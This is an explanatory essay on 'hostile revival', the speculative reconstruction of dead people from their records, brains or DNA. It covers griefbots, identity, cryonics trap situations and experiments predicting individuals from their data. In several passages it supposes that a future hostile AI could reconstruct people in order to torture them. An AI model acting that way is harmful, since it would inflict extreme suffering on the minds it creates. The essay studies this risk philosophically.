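# Protecting people against hostile future revival: data deletion, do-not-reconstruct directives and control of the technology

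## What is hostile revival, and who would it harm?

Hostile revival is the hypothetical reconstruction of a dead person by an agent that intends to harm the reconstructed person or does not care whether it does. Most people who worry about it have a future artificial intelligence in mind. The agent would work from traces, which are any surviving records that carry information about someone, including messages, recordings, DNA, preserved tissue, and what other people wrote down or remember. Nobody can bring back a conscious person this way today, and it is an open question whether anybody ever will.

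The idea of hostile revival grew out of a small literature on technological resurrection, written mostly by people who hope it will happen. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov trace this hope back to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian thinker who wanted to collect the atoms of the dead. Later approaches include cryonics (storing bodies or brains at very low temperatures) and then "digital immortality", in which people record as much of their lives as they can so that a future AI can rebuild them. Turchin and Chernyakov add that no method of revival is currently possible.

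The fear is that someone hostile could control the revival. Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* proposes simulating all of human history to bring everyone back, and lists among the ethical problems that a hostile AI could do the same to torture people. Debates on revival often call this an s-risk. Strictly, the term means a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, but here it usually means extreme suffering that the revived person cannot escape, which the philosopher Daniel Story calls a trap situation.

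People who take the danger seriously can consider three defences. They can leave or keep fewer traces of themselves. They can record a do-not-reconstruct directive, an instruction that no one is to build a model of them after death. Or they can support controls on who can reconstruct people.

### Three things called revival

An imitation bot, also called a griefbot, deadbot or ghostbot, is a present-day AI system that talks or appears as a dead person. According to Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, developers usually take the posts, emails, texts, photos and voice recordings that someone left and use them to make a language model answer in the first person as that person. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda built such a bot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko. In 2021 Joshua Barbeau became widely known for chatting with a simulation of his fiancée on the website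 Project December, eight years after her death. Chinese startups have since sold a simple moving, speaking avatar for as little as ¥20, about three dollars.

These bots are an established product. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found 29 human afterlife services among the 93 systems it audited. The search was mainly in English, so the world total is probably higher. The bots differ in how far they go beyond the record. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot of his late father that replies only with exact quotations from what his father left behind. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) contrasts this with systems that compose new statements in character, comment on events after the person's death, and may carry out tasks with little oversight.

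Unwanted reconstruction already happens with AI avatars. Fans of the late singer Qiao Renliang made one of him without asking, and his parents protested that the video "exposed scars". The video hurt his parents, but nobody seriously claims that the avatar itself felt anything.

A model that predicts a person's choices need not sound like that person. Researchers have partly achieved such prediction with living volunteers. Park and colleagues interviewed people for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), agents of this kind matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they took it twice. Survey answers are fairly easy to predict, though, and *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not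 Tell an LLM About You* (2026) concludes that interviews reveal a person's traits but not the policies by which they make decisions. A hostile actor might use a good predictor to impersonate someone or manipulate their family, but if the predictor has no experiences, there is no revived person to hurt.

The fear of torture concerns a conscious mind that believes it is the dead person. One way to create such a mind is what the philosopher David Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines a superintelligent AI reconstructing a person from brain scans, medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings and the testimony of others. He thinks the AI could make a lot of progress even with limited records, because all human minds share a structure, which limits what any one of them could have been like.

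Hostile revival is speculation about a distant technology. No one can yet copy even a brain that is available for study. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method yet records every spike of every neuron in a whole brain, in any organism.

Would a reconstruction in software feel anything? Chalmers sets out two camps. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, and his main argument runs through a thought experiment. Imagine that surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. His behaviour never changes, and he goes on saying that he is conscious. There are three possibilities:

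- His experience vanishes at a single replacement, which seems extremely unlikely for so small a change.
- It fades bit by bit while he sincerely reports that nothing is different, which would put him badly out of touch with his own mind.
- It stays throughout. Chalmers finds this the most plausible by far, and infers that a fully replaced brain would be conscious too.

The argument applies to systems that duplicate the brain's inner workings, and much less to a model that someone has adjusted until its outward behaviour fits the records. Turchin concedes that the simplest method, adjusting a general model of a human mind to match the data, would yield a rough model, something like "a very advanced chat-bot". A hostile agent could therefore own something that passes for the dead person but isn't conscious. If the biological theorists are right, no software reconstruction would be conscious,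 and the danger would be limited to cases where someone repairs or regrows an actual brain.

### The chain a hostile revival needs

Four things have to hold together before anyone suffers a hostile revival.

| Link | What it requires | Defence that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces survive | Enough records, tissue or memories remain to specify the person | Deleting data, or never creating it |
| Someone can use them | An agent has both the traces and the technology | Control of the technology |
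| Someone wants to | An agent has a motive, or is indifferent to the harm | A directive, but only with agents who respect the wishes of the dead |
| Nobody stops them | No law, guardian, rival or safeguard intervenes | A directive, which gives others grounds to act; control of the technology |

The probability of the whole is a product, with each link conditional on the ones before it:

P(hostile revival) = P(traces survive) × P(someone can use them, given traces) × P(someone wants to, given both) × P(nobody stops them, given all three)

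Breaking one link completely is enough to prevent hostile revival. Weakening several also helps, since halving two of the factors reduces the risk as much as cutting one to a quarter. But the links are not independent, and this matters more than the arithmetic. An AI able to rebuild a mind from old emails would probably also be hard for courts and executors to restrain, so the last factor may be close to one in exactly the cases people fear. The risk also grows over time, because traces can survive for centuries and the other three links need to come together only once.

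None of the three defences does much to change a hostile agent's motive. An agent that wants to cause suffering has no reason to honour a do-not-reconstruct directive, though the directive may persuade a grieving son or a law-abiding company.

### Information-theoretic death

Deletion would be complete when nothing remained from which anyone could ever recover the person. In 1992, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle named a very similar state "information-theoretic death". According to the current wording of his page *Information-Theoretic Death*, a person is dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are "so disrupted that it is no longer possible in principle to recover them". A person is not dead by this definition if someone could still infer their memory and personality and so restore them.

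Merkle distinguishes information-theoretic death from legal and clinical death. A court may declare a sailor dead who is alive on a desert island. If a patient has refused resuscitation, a doctor may pronounce them dead when their heart stops, even though a team could have restarted it. Merkle's analogy is a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but the magnetic pattern on its disk still holds all the stored data, and an engineer could recover it with enough effort. Information-theoretic death corresponds to the destruction of the disk. Merkle's own example is a heart attack followed by cremation.

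The definition assumes that a particular brain defines a mind, that the brain is a physical object governed by physical law, and that a finite number of bits can describe any physical object of limited size. It also depends on our current understanding of physics. Merkle allows that even this kind of death could be reversible if some form of time travel proved feasible.

Merkle devised the criterion of information-theoretic death in defence of cryonics, to argue that a well-preserved patient might not be dead yet. Someone who fears hostile revival would want to meet that criterion, but it concerns only the brain. Cremation destroys a man's brain but not his letters, his videos or his sister's memories of him, which are the kinds of material Chalmers suggests using for reconstructive uploading. Turchin and Chernyakov likewise hold that hypothetical technologies might recover a mind after the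 brain is completely destroyed. Such records may support only a resemblance, but if they are enough to infer a person's memory and personality, cremation alone does not bring about information-theoretic death.

### Would the revived person be you?

If every step in the chain holds, and a conscious mind with a dead woman's memories wakes under the control of someone hostile, somebody suffers. Whether that is the woman who died depends on what makes a person the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that.

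Chalmers calls the two answers optimistic and pessimistic. On the optimistic view, being reconstructed is like waking from a long coma. On the pessimistic view, the reconstruction is at best a copy, and the original stays dead. These names suit people who hope to survive, but they work less well for people who fear being tortured.

The pessimist can point to a case where the original survives. If someone scans Dave without hurting him and runs the result on a computer, there are then two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and that DigiDave is a branch or a duplicate. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the old body lives, it is hard to see why killing the old body should turn him into Dave.

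The optimist starts with a case of gradual replacement, in which 1% of Dave's brain is replaced with equivalent circuits each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement ends his life, and if none does, the wholly artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. If the process is then sped up from years to seconds, it is hard to say at what speed he would no longer survive.

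Derek Parfit offered a way between them in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If one person splits into two equally good successors, they cannot both be identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, the carrying over of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. He called this relation R. A person can have R with two successors at once, and connectedness comes in degrees. On this account, Dave has the relation that matters with both BioDave and DigiDave.

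Turchin goes further with his "copy-friendly" view, on which a copy is you if you could not tell from your own experience whether you were the copy or the original. He and Chernyakov distinguish informational identity, the measurable similarity of two minds, from observer identity, which concerns whether an exact copy of me would be me. They regard the second as unresolved for now, but in his own paper Turchin writes that if there is no soul, the copy-friendly theory is probably true. That inference is too quick, because a biological theorist of identity also rejects the soul but holds that a person survives only if the brain or the organism does.

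Survival is also harder to defend for the dead than for Dave. Gradual replacement is persuasive because an unbroken series of working brains connects the first to the last, and a reconstruction from records has no such series. Chalmers expects people to judge such a reconstruction much as they judge other kinds of uploading, and says he leans towards optimism but is unsure. He reports a 2009 survey of professional philosophers in which 38% leaned towards survival in a teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, and 31% towards death. In 2020, about a thousand philosophers answered a question on uploading itself, and 54% chose death and 27.5% survival.

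If the optimists are right, or if Parfit is right that R is what matters and enough of it carries over, the dead woman had the same self-interested reason to fear hostile revival that anyone has to fear being tortured next year. She may have had more reason, since an agent could run many copies of her, and each would continue her equally well.

If the reconstruction is someone new, the original person has no self-interested reason to prevent it. The remaining reasons are a duty to the new mind, which suffers just as much whoever it is, and whatever respect others owe to the original person's wishes. Erasing her records may spare one particular mind without reducing the number of victims, because a cruel agent that finds no traces of her can use someone else's or invent a victim from nothing.

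Few people can be certain of either view, and a person who thinks the optimists have a 25% chance of being right still has some self-interested reason for concern.

### Can anyone wrong the dead?

The respect owed to her wishes raises an older dispute about whether events after a person's death can harm that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls the claim that they can the "posthumous harm thesis".

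Ernest Partridge denied that the dead can be harmed. According to *The interests of the dead*, he argued that interests need someone to have them, and that after death there is no one to have them, so no interests remain to be damaged. He thought duties to the dead fail for the same reason, since they would commit us to saying "We owe X to P, and there is no P".

George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg replied that the victim is the person as she was when alive. Suppose a woman cares deeply that nobody should build a bot of her, and her brother builds one a year after her funeral. On their view, the bot makes it true that something she cared about while alive was going to fail, without changing the past. Critics answer that harm must make a difference to the victim's own condition, and the bot made none to hers. Anyone who applies this consistently must also say that a betrayal she never discovers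 does not harm her, and some philosophers accept this. *Welfare and Harm After Death* defends the opposite conclusion, that events outside a person's lifetime may affect her welfare, but acknowledges that its case is incomplete.

This dispute matters most for imitation bots and much less for conscious revival. If a consciously revived mind is the dead woman, the subject Partridge says is missing exists again, and tormenting her harms her as it would any living person. If the mind is a new person, tormenting it harms that person in the same way. An imitation bot brings no subject back, so a complaint on the dead woman's own behalf needs something like the argument of Pitcher and Feinberg. Without that argument, the case for honouring her directive rests on the interests of the living, both relatives such as Qiao's parents and people who want to know now that their own instructions will count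 later.

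## How much of a person's record would a reconstruction need?

Deleting records protects someone only if a reconstruction would have needed them. Nobody has made a reconstruction, so nobody knows how much of a person's record it would need. So far there is theoretical work on the problem, mostly Turchin's, and a growing set of experiments in which researchers try to predict or imitate living people from their records.

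### Working back from traces to a mind

Reconstructing a person from her emails, for example, means inferring the memories and habits that led her to write them. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and such problems are hard when many different causes could have produced the same evidence.

Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, gives the example of the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The obvious rule is f(x) = x², which makes the next number 36. But another rule fits just as well:

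f(x) = x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

It gives the same five numbers and then 156. We prefer x² because it is simpler, but we would need more numbers to find out whether we are right.

A person's records leave far more room for alternatives. Turchin estimates that a full description of the brain's connections would take about 10¹⁶ bytes, while everything a person says and does in 70 years comes to about 2 × 10¹² bytes, some 5,000 times less. He concludes that nobody could recover a brain's wiring from behaviour alone, but he thinks a reconstruction wouldn't need it, since people lose neurons and forget most of each day and are still the same person. He would accept a reconstruction that behaves as the person would have, within some margin of error.

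Probability theory gives the general form of the problem:

P(mind | traces) ∝ P(traces | mind) × P(mind)

The last term is what the builder knows about human minds before reading any of the woman's emails. This general model covers what people share, such as the grammar of their language or a fear of falling. The middle term measures how well a candidate mind accounts for the records, and it is the only term that contains information specific to her. Turchin sorts facts about a person in a similar way. Common facts don't need to be preserved, and random facts, such as the shape of a thumbnail, predict almost nothing. The valuable facts both distinguish the person from others and predict what they would do.

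Some traces can identify a person but reveal very little about her. For example, 33 yes-or-no answers can in principle single out one person among eight billion. Turchin compares such traces, using handwriting as his example, to a cryptographic hash, a short code that can confirm which file it came from but can't be used to recover the file. He expects a superintelligent AI to learn much more from such traces than we can. But if two different minds would have left exactly the same traces, even the most intelligent AI could not determine which one left them.

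### Turchin's routes

Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* describes several ways an AI might reconstruct a person, some much more speculative than others.

Systems already extrapolate from a person's text by reading their posts in order and predicting the next one, without an explicit model of the mind behind them. Today's imitation bots use versions of this method.

Adjusting a general model would mean implanting memories in a generic human mind and testing its behaviour until it matches the original person's. Nobody has such a mind to start from. The nearest method in use is fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on one person's messages, but a language model is a model of text rather than of a human mind.

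A third route, simulating a person's whole life, is pure speculation. The AI would start from the person's DNA and early circumstances, simulate their childhood, and correct the simulation against whatever facts survive. Turchin suggests this for people who left few records. But DNA and circumstances don't determine who someone becomes. Identical twins share their DNA and usually a home, yet they become different people. Turchin himself lists random processes in the brain among the sources of individuality, and he proposes filling gaps in the records with random data.

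He briefly mentions other routes, which are also speculative. An AI might search by brute force for a mind that turns the known inputs into the known outputs, or treat every record as evidence for or against hypotheses about who the person was.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a man leaves a lifetime of messages totaling 5 million words, about two-thirds of what Isaac Asimov had published by the age of 49. At about 6 characters a word, that is 30 million characters. Readers of English can guess most letters from the ones before, so if each character carries about 1 bit of new information, the messages hold about 30 million bits.

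5,000,000 words × 6 characters × 1 bit = 30,000,000 bits

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the size of human memory by testing how much people retained of words and pictures. Turchin reports the result as about a billion bits. By that estimate, the messages are 3% of the size of the man's memory.

This figure is too generous in one way, because much of what people write is repetitive and about everyday matters such as trains and dinner. Landauer's total also covers what people can consciously remember, and leaves out temperament, skills and reactions such as feeling sick at the sight of a hospital, none of which even a long message necessarily reveals.

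It is also too strict, because much of the billion bits is shared knowledge, such as vocabulary and general facts, which a general model would supply. A sentence can also be evidence for far more than it states. Turchin guesses, with no measurement behind the figure, that about 10 megabytes would hold a person's "essential memories". The same 5 million words take up 30 megabytes uncompressed, so by that standard the man has left three times what is needed, provided he wrote about the right things. The estimate is too unreliable to plan around, since a change of yardstick can move it from 3% to 300%.

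DNA shows the weakness of counting bits even more clearly. Turchin estimates that the part of a genome that varies between individuals holds about 125 megabytes, or a billion bits. This matches Landauer's figure for memory, although DNA contains none of a person's memories.

### Experiments on living people

Researchers can at least measure how well a model built from someone's records predicts that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, which produced transcripts of around 6,500 words. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the person, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey that the person had answered separately. The 85% figure given earlier, which is relative to how consistent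 people's own answers were, comes from the first version of the study. The researchers have since rerun the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and have fuller results.

| What the prediction used | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
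| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time, with no information about any individual. Using the interview closes half the gap between that baseline and the rate at which people repeat their own answers, and using the interview and surveys together closes two-thirds. Scores like 85% obscure how much this personal information adds, because an agent that knows only demographic facts would score 76% on the same measure.

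Park and colleagues looked at where the improvement came from. The interviews stated the answer outright for about one question in ten, and contained something the model could infer it from for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. But the interviews and surveys did not help predict participants' choices in five games played for real money. With them, the average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 using demographic facts alone and 0.28 when predicting the average choice every time.

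Other studies are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to be rebuilt from data. In 2025 a team led by Olivier Toubia released about 2,000 "digital twins", each a language model prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and asked their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer came to its human's on the response scale, with 1 as a perfect match. Twins with the full record scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

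The full record did help to predict who would score higher than whom, but the average correlation between twins and humans was still only 0.20, against 0.145 with demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues explain the failure in terms of the inverse problem. The language model starts from a general pattern of how people answer, and the personal data do not move it far enough from that pattern. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers.

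*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites another analysis of the Toubia twins, by Florès, in which accuracy was 0.757 with 500 of a person's own answers and 0.765 with demographics alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models estimate people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many models with a low average error simply gave estimates close to the population average.

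Park and colleagues tested their new agents for the same fault. Agents built from interviews and surveys matched their own person 73% of the time and matched a generic simulation 64% of the time, so a rich record can produce an agent that is specific to its person. Park's results may differ from Peng's partly because of the questions. Park's agents did well on attitudes to religion, politics and family, which interviews tend to cover, while Peng's twins faced unfamiliar tasks on many subjects. A revived person would wake up in a very unfamiliar situation, so Peng's result is the better guide to how faithful a reconstruction would be.

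One of Park's comparisons suggests that a better model could not make up for a poor record. The researchers fine-tuned an open language model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. The model then reached 75.2% when given interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% when given demographic facts, which was barely better than guessing the most common answer.

### Imitating a friend

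Private messages are closer to what most people leave behind. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 72,652 messages from ten years of one volunteer's chats. They generated replies with several methods, mixed them with the volunteer's real replies, and asked judges to rank them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers, who had read a short profile, ranked one of the AI methods above the real person. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first most often. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. Adding older messages made the imitation's text more similar to the real replies up to about eight years' worth, after which the similarity levelled off and slightly declined. People change, and what someone wrote at 20 can make a model of them at 35 less accurate.

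Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used live conversation to test an AI imitator of the lead author, built from 434,085 messages he had sent or received, a personality test and a short autobiography. A friend or colleague chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, then had to say which was really him. When the AI competed against another friend pretending to be him, judges picked the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the real author, they picked him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. People who knew each other well also did poorly in an earlier all-human version, finding the right person in 17 of 30 rounds.

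The rules of the game also prevented it from testing memory. Players discussed set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, because a question about what someone gave you for your birthday would have ended the contest at once. A model can sound like a man and share his opinions without knowing what happened on his birthday. Survey answers don't test memory either, since an agent may report correctly that a woman is religious and distrusts Congress without remembering her church or why she lost that trust. None of these experiments tests for experience, because they compare only outputs.

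### DNA, recordings and preserved brains

Some sources contain information that text leaves out. Turchin rates video as the best external record because it captures speech, movement, emotion and setting together. DNA narrows down what a person's body and some of their temperament were like. Relatives' memories are biased, but they may include events that nobody wrote down. Companies also hold data they collected for other purposes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that market-research panels already have hundreds of answers per person over many years, but that no set of inputs fully captures anyone.

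All of these are things a mind produced or grew from. With a preserved brain, a future builder could instead read the connections directly and would have much less to infer. The company Nectome claims to preserve brains well enough for that. *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), the company's announcement of its service, says that its method keeps every synapse and nearly every protein in place, and that the preserved body lasts for centuries at −32°C. The company also says that no technology for revival exists yet.

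These claims come from the seller, but they have some outside support. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that judges brain images, awarded Aurelia Song its large-mammal prize in 2018 for a pig brain preserved by an earlier form of the technique. A good image of synapses shows that the structure has survived, but Nectome's claim that structure alone is enough to restore a memory is an inference from current neuroscience.

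A preserved brain is also very hard to leave by accident. Nectome says that its procedure must begin within 12 minutes of death, so it accepts only people who schedule their deaths through medical aid in dying. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* describes experiments from the 1980s in which a 30-minute delay extensively damaged the synapses of cats. Someone who fears hostile revival can avoid leaving a preserved brain by not signing up. Those who do sign up can tell Nectome to cremate them if it is about to lose custody of their bodies.

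### What partial deletion leaves behind

Park's shortened interviews are the closest thing to a test of partial deletion. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth, about 1,300 words, kept roughly three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographic facts. Attitudes and temperament show up throughout what a person says, so a small sample reveals most of what a large one does.

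Memories of particular events are probably easier to remove from the record than personality is. If a woman described the week her father died in a single email, deleting that email may remove the week from the record. Someone who deletes most of her messages could therefore erase much of her past from the record while leaving her personality largely recoverable. A builder would have to invent the missing events, and the result might be a mind with her anxieties and sense of humour but a fictional childhood.

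Turchin calls faulty copies of a real person damaged minds, and argues that they would outnumber accurate ones. For a description n bits long, one version is exactly right, n versions are wrong by one bit, and n(n − 1)/2 are wrong by two. He was writing about minds generated from random numbers, most of which would be gibberish. A good general model would fill the gaps with plausible human material, so its mistakes would more often be false memories than broken thoughts. But Turchin quotes an objection from a commenter, MakoYass, that minds assembled without a real history would have contradictory memories and personalities that don't fit their experiences. A builder who wanted to help would try to prevent that, but a hostile or indifferent one might not.

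A copy built from fewer records would be no less able to suffer. People share the capacity for pain, panic and loneliness, so the copy would get it from the general model, which nobody can delete by erasing their own records. Missing records could even increase the number of victims, because more candidate minds would fit the remaining traces, and a builder determined to include the right one would have to make more of them. If the builder tests candidates and discards those that fail, each discarded candidate might also be conscious.

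Turchin argues in *Digital Immortality* that refusing to leave good records raises the share of bad replicas, which would be a reason not to delete them. This holds only if the builder will go ahead however poor the records are. A builder who wants to recreate a particular woman, and can tell that her records are too thin, may give up. How much a half-accurate copy should worry her depends on whether it would be her. Either way, if she deletes the records of her memories but leaves those that show her temperament, someone could still suffer as a copy of her.

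## Does the risk of suffering make it worse to be reconstructable?

Most people who hope for revival see it as a benefit they may never receive. People who fear hostile revival think that some revivals would be far worse than staying dead, and a few of them conclude that it is better to leave nothing from which they could be reconstructed. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in connection with cryonics, where the choice is between paying a company to preserve your brain and being buried or cremated.

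### The "nothing to lose" argument

Robert Ettinger made the first serious proposal for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). He wrote that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave", even for people who doubt what future science will manage. The frozen might wake to a long new life, and with bad luck they would only stay dead, as they would have in a grave. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, calls this the standard argument and finds versions of it throughout the cryonics movement. The bioethicist David Shaw, for example, describes the possible benefits of cryonics as "virtually infinite" and compares the argument to Pascal's Wager, which holds that belief in God is prudent because heaven would be infinitely good.

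In game theory terms, preservation weakly dominates burial, which means that it never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. People can choose a weakly dominant option without estimating probabilities, so the argument appeals even to those who think revival very unlikely. It leaves out the price of $80,000 or more, but users usually pay through life insurance, and many advocates consider the cost trivial compared with the benefit of revival. In 2010 the physicist Gregory Benford called cryonics "a rational gamble" in the magazine Lightspeed, especially given that life insurance covers the payment.

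Story's main objection is that the argument leaves out revivals that go badly. Adding them gives three cases:

| Choice | Revival never works | Revival works and goes well | Revival works and goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Death | A long further life | Misery with no way out |
| Burial or cremation | Death | Death | Death |

In the last column, burial is the better choice, so preservation does not dominate it.

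### Trap situations

Story defines a trap situation as one in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and the person is unable to end it. Such situations already happen. Story mentions people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease whose depression no treatment relieves, and prisoners whose captors slowly torture them to death.

Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, an earlier essay for general readers, imagines four ways in which revival could become a trap:

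- Brain damage: preservation injures a woman's brain beyond repair, and advanced medicine keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia.
- Environmental mismatch: she cannot adjust to a society unlike any she knew, and that society forbids suicide and can enforce the ban.
- Valuable specimen: few people from her century survive, so researchers study her by barbaric methods and will not let her die.
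- Mind upload: a technology company runs her mind in a virtual world at 1,000 times normal speed. Its residents earn it money, so it does not let them leave. In 50 years of real time, she lives through 50,000 years of depression.

In the 2024 paper Story raises the speed to 10,000 times, which makes it 500,000 years.

Story ignores the possibility that we live in a simulation whose owners plan to punish cryonics users with billions of years of agony, because no evidence supports it. He also ignores a botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain before permanent death, since that is about as bad as never waking up. He does count the possibility that future humans or a superintelligent AI will run agonising experiments on revived people, because we know that intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it suits them, and a person from the distant past would be a rare source of information.

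Ettinger expected that some people might dislike the future, and answered that they could kill themselves or go back into the freezer, but people in a trap can do neither. Supporters of cryonics have a better answer to the brain damage case. They say that medicine able to revive a preserved brain could probably also heal it, and that careful custodians would wait until it could. But a body may stay in storage through great social changes, and nobody can promise that its last custodians will be careful.

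The trap objection shows that preservation carries a risk. Story doesn't need to estimate how likely a trap is, because a single realistic case in which preservation turns out worse is enough to rule out weak dominance. Preservation may still be worth the risk, since people reasonably accept some chance of a terrible loss when the likely gain is large enough. Story allows that cryonics "might still be a good risky bet", but doubts that anyone can tell at present. In 2022 he went a little further and called refusal "arguably the safer and better option". Refusal is safer because it avoids the trap, but calling it better requires some idea of the odds, which he says he doesn't have.

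Someone can take traps seriously and still defend cryonics. Thau (2020), one of only a few authors Story credits with noticing the danger, asks in *Cryonics for all?* whether governments should pay for cryonics, encourage it or even require it. She argues from a general principle of beneficence for promoting it, and says that respect for autonomy also counts in favour. But beneficence supports preserving people only if revival would on balance be good for them, so her case also depends on the odds. Compulsory preservation would also be hard to defend to someone who fears a trap, because it would take away their surest way of keeping their brain out of one.

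### Can anyone judge life in the far future?

Story also argues that people cannot tell in advance how good a revival would be for them. He borrows the term "transformative experience" from the philosopher L. A. Paul for an experience in which a person learns what something is like and also comes to want different things. For example, a woman who has not yet had a child does not know in enough detail what being a parent is like, and the goals she would judge it by, such as travelling the world, may no longer be her goals afterwards. Waking up in the distant future would probably change a person at least as much. Story compares this to the position of someone in 400 BCE, who would have no good way of knowing whether life in the United States today would be good for them.

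Story applies this to both hopeful and fearful claims about revival, but it seems to weaken the hopeful ones more. A woman would need to know a great deal about a future society to say whether she would enjoy living there, but almost nothing about it to say that being tortured there would be bad for her. Story still thinks someone can rationally choose revival out of curiosity about what the future is like and who they would become in it. Ethnographers report that this motive is common among cryonics users.

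### From frozen brains to records

In a 2022 essay about preserved bodies, Story assumed that people who refuse preservation are safe, writing that a death without it "will certainly not lead to a Trap Situation". If someone in the future can reconstruct people from their records, this is wrong, because cremation leaves those records intact.

The trap objection also applies to reconstruction from records, because the dead cannot choose the conditions of their revival, whether someone starts from a brain or from their emails. Even Turchin, who would like AI to bring everyone back, lists the resurrection of people against their will among the ethical problems of his plan. People have even less control over their records than over a preserved body, because the body has one custodian, who might keep a promise, while a phone company, an ex-husband and a data broker may all hold copies of the same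 conversation.

However, a woman who rejects cryonics can avoid it by not signing up, whereas one who rejects reconstruction has to find and delete years of material about herself, and she may never finish. Deletion lowers her chance of revival but may not eliminate it.

A reconstruction from records also has a weaker claim to be the same person than a repaired brain does, so a trap threatens the original person's interests less. Story's "valuable specimen" was valuable because so few people had been preserved, whereas billions now leave records.

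### The stronger claim as a formula

Someone who says that it is worse to be reconstructable than to be lost is claiming more than Story does. The claim needs probabilities and values. Let g be the probability of a good revival and h the probability of a hostile one. Let G be how good the first would be for the person and −H how bad the second would be, with non-existence at zero. Then:

Value of being reconstructable = gG − hH

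This is negative, and it is worse to be reconstructable, when

hH > gG, or equivalently H/G > g/h

Suppose that g is 5% and h is 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has any data from which to estimate them. The condition becomes 0.001 × H > 0.05 × G, so H has to be more than 50 times G. Being reconstructable would then be a bad deal only if a hostile revival is more than 50 times as bad as a good revival is good. Other guesses give very different thresholds:

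| Good revival (g) | Hostile revival (h) | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5 × G |
| 5% | 0.1% | 50 × G |
| 5% | 0.001% | 5,000 × G |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 50 × G |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 × G |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 × G |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of g to h. A sceptic who thinks conscious reconstruction is ten times less likely than an enthusiast does should divide both probabilities by ten, which leaves the threshold unchanged. So doubts about the technology do not settle whether revival would be good or bad on balance, but they do matter when a person weighs the prospect of revival against ordinary concerns. If reconstruction is very unlikely, her children's wish to keep her letters may easily outweigh both the expected benefit (gG) and the expected harm (hH).

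Doubts about whether a reconstruction would be her work in a similar way. If any reconstruction has a 25% chance of being her, both terms shrink to a quarter and the threshold stays the same. But the chance may be higher for a good reconstruction than for a hostile one, because a builder who wants to bring her back will probably try harder to get her right than one who only wants a subject for experiments. If the chance is 50% for the good reconstruction and 25% for the hostile one, the threshold doubles from 50 to 100.

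The formula also compares being reconstructable with being completely lost, and deletion may achieve only part of that. For someone who deletes some of her records, the relevant numbers are how far each probability falls. Deletion is worthwhile when

(fall in h) × H > (fall in g) × G

Suppose a woman deletes most of her messages. A careful builder who wants an accurate result may give up, so g falls from 5% to 2.5%. A careless one may go ahead with whatever is left, so h falls only from 0.1% to 0.09%. Deletion then makes sense only if H is more than 250 times G. If she instead gives her archive to someone she trusts and deletes only the copies held by companies, h might fall by half, to 0.05%, and g only to 4.5%. The threshold would then be 10 times G, so which records a person deletes could matter more than how many.

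All these sums are simplified because they treat revival as a single event. Being revived by a kind society does not stop someone else from making another copy later. If that is likely, g and h should stand for the expected number of revivals of each type. A thousand copies made by a cruel agent would then count as a thousand revivals, as would a thousand happy copies made by a kind society.

### How bad is extreme suffering?

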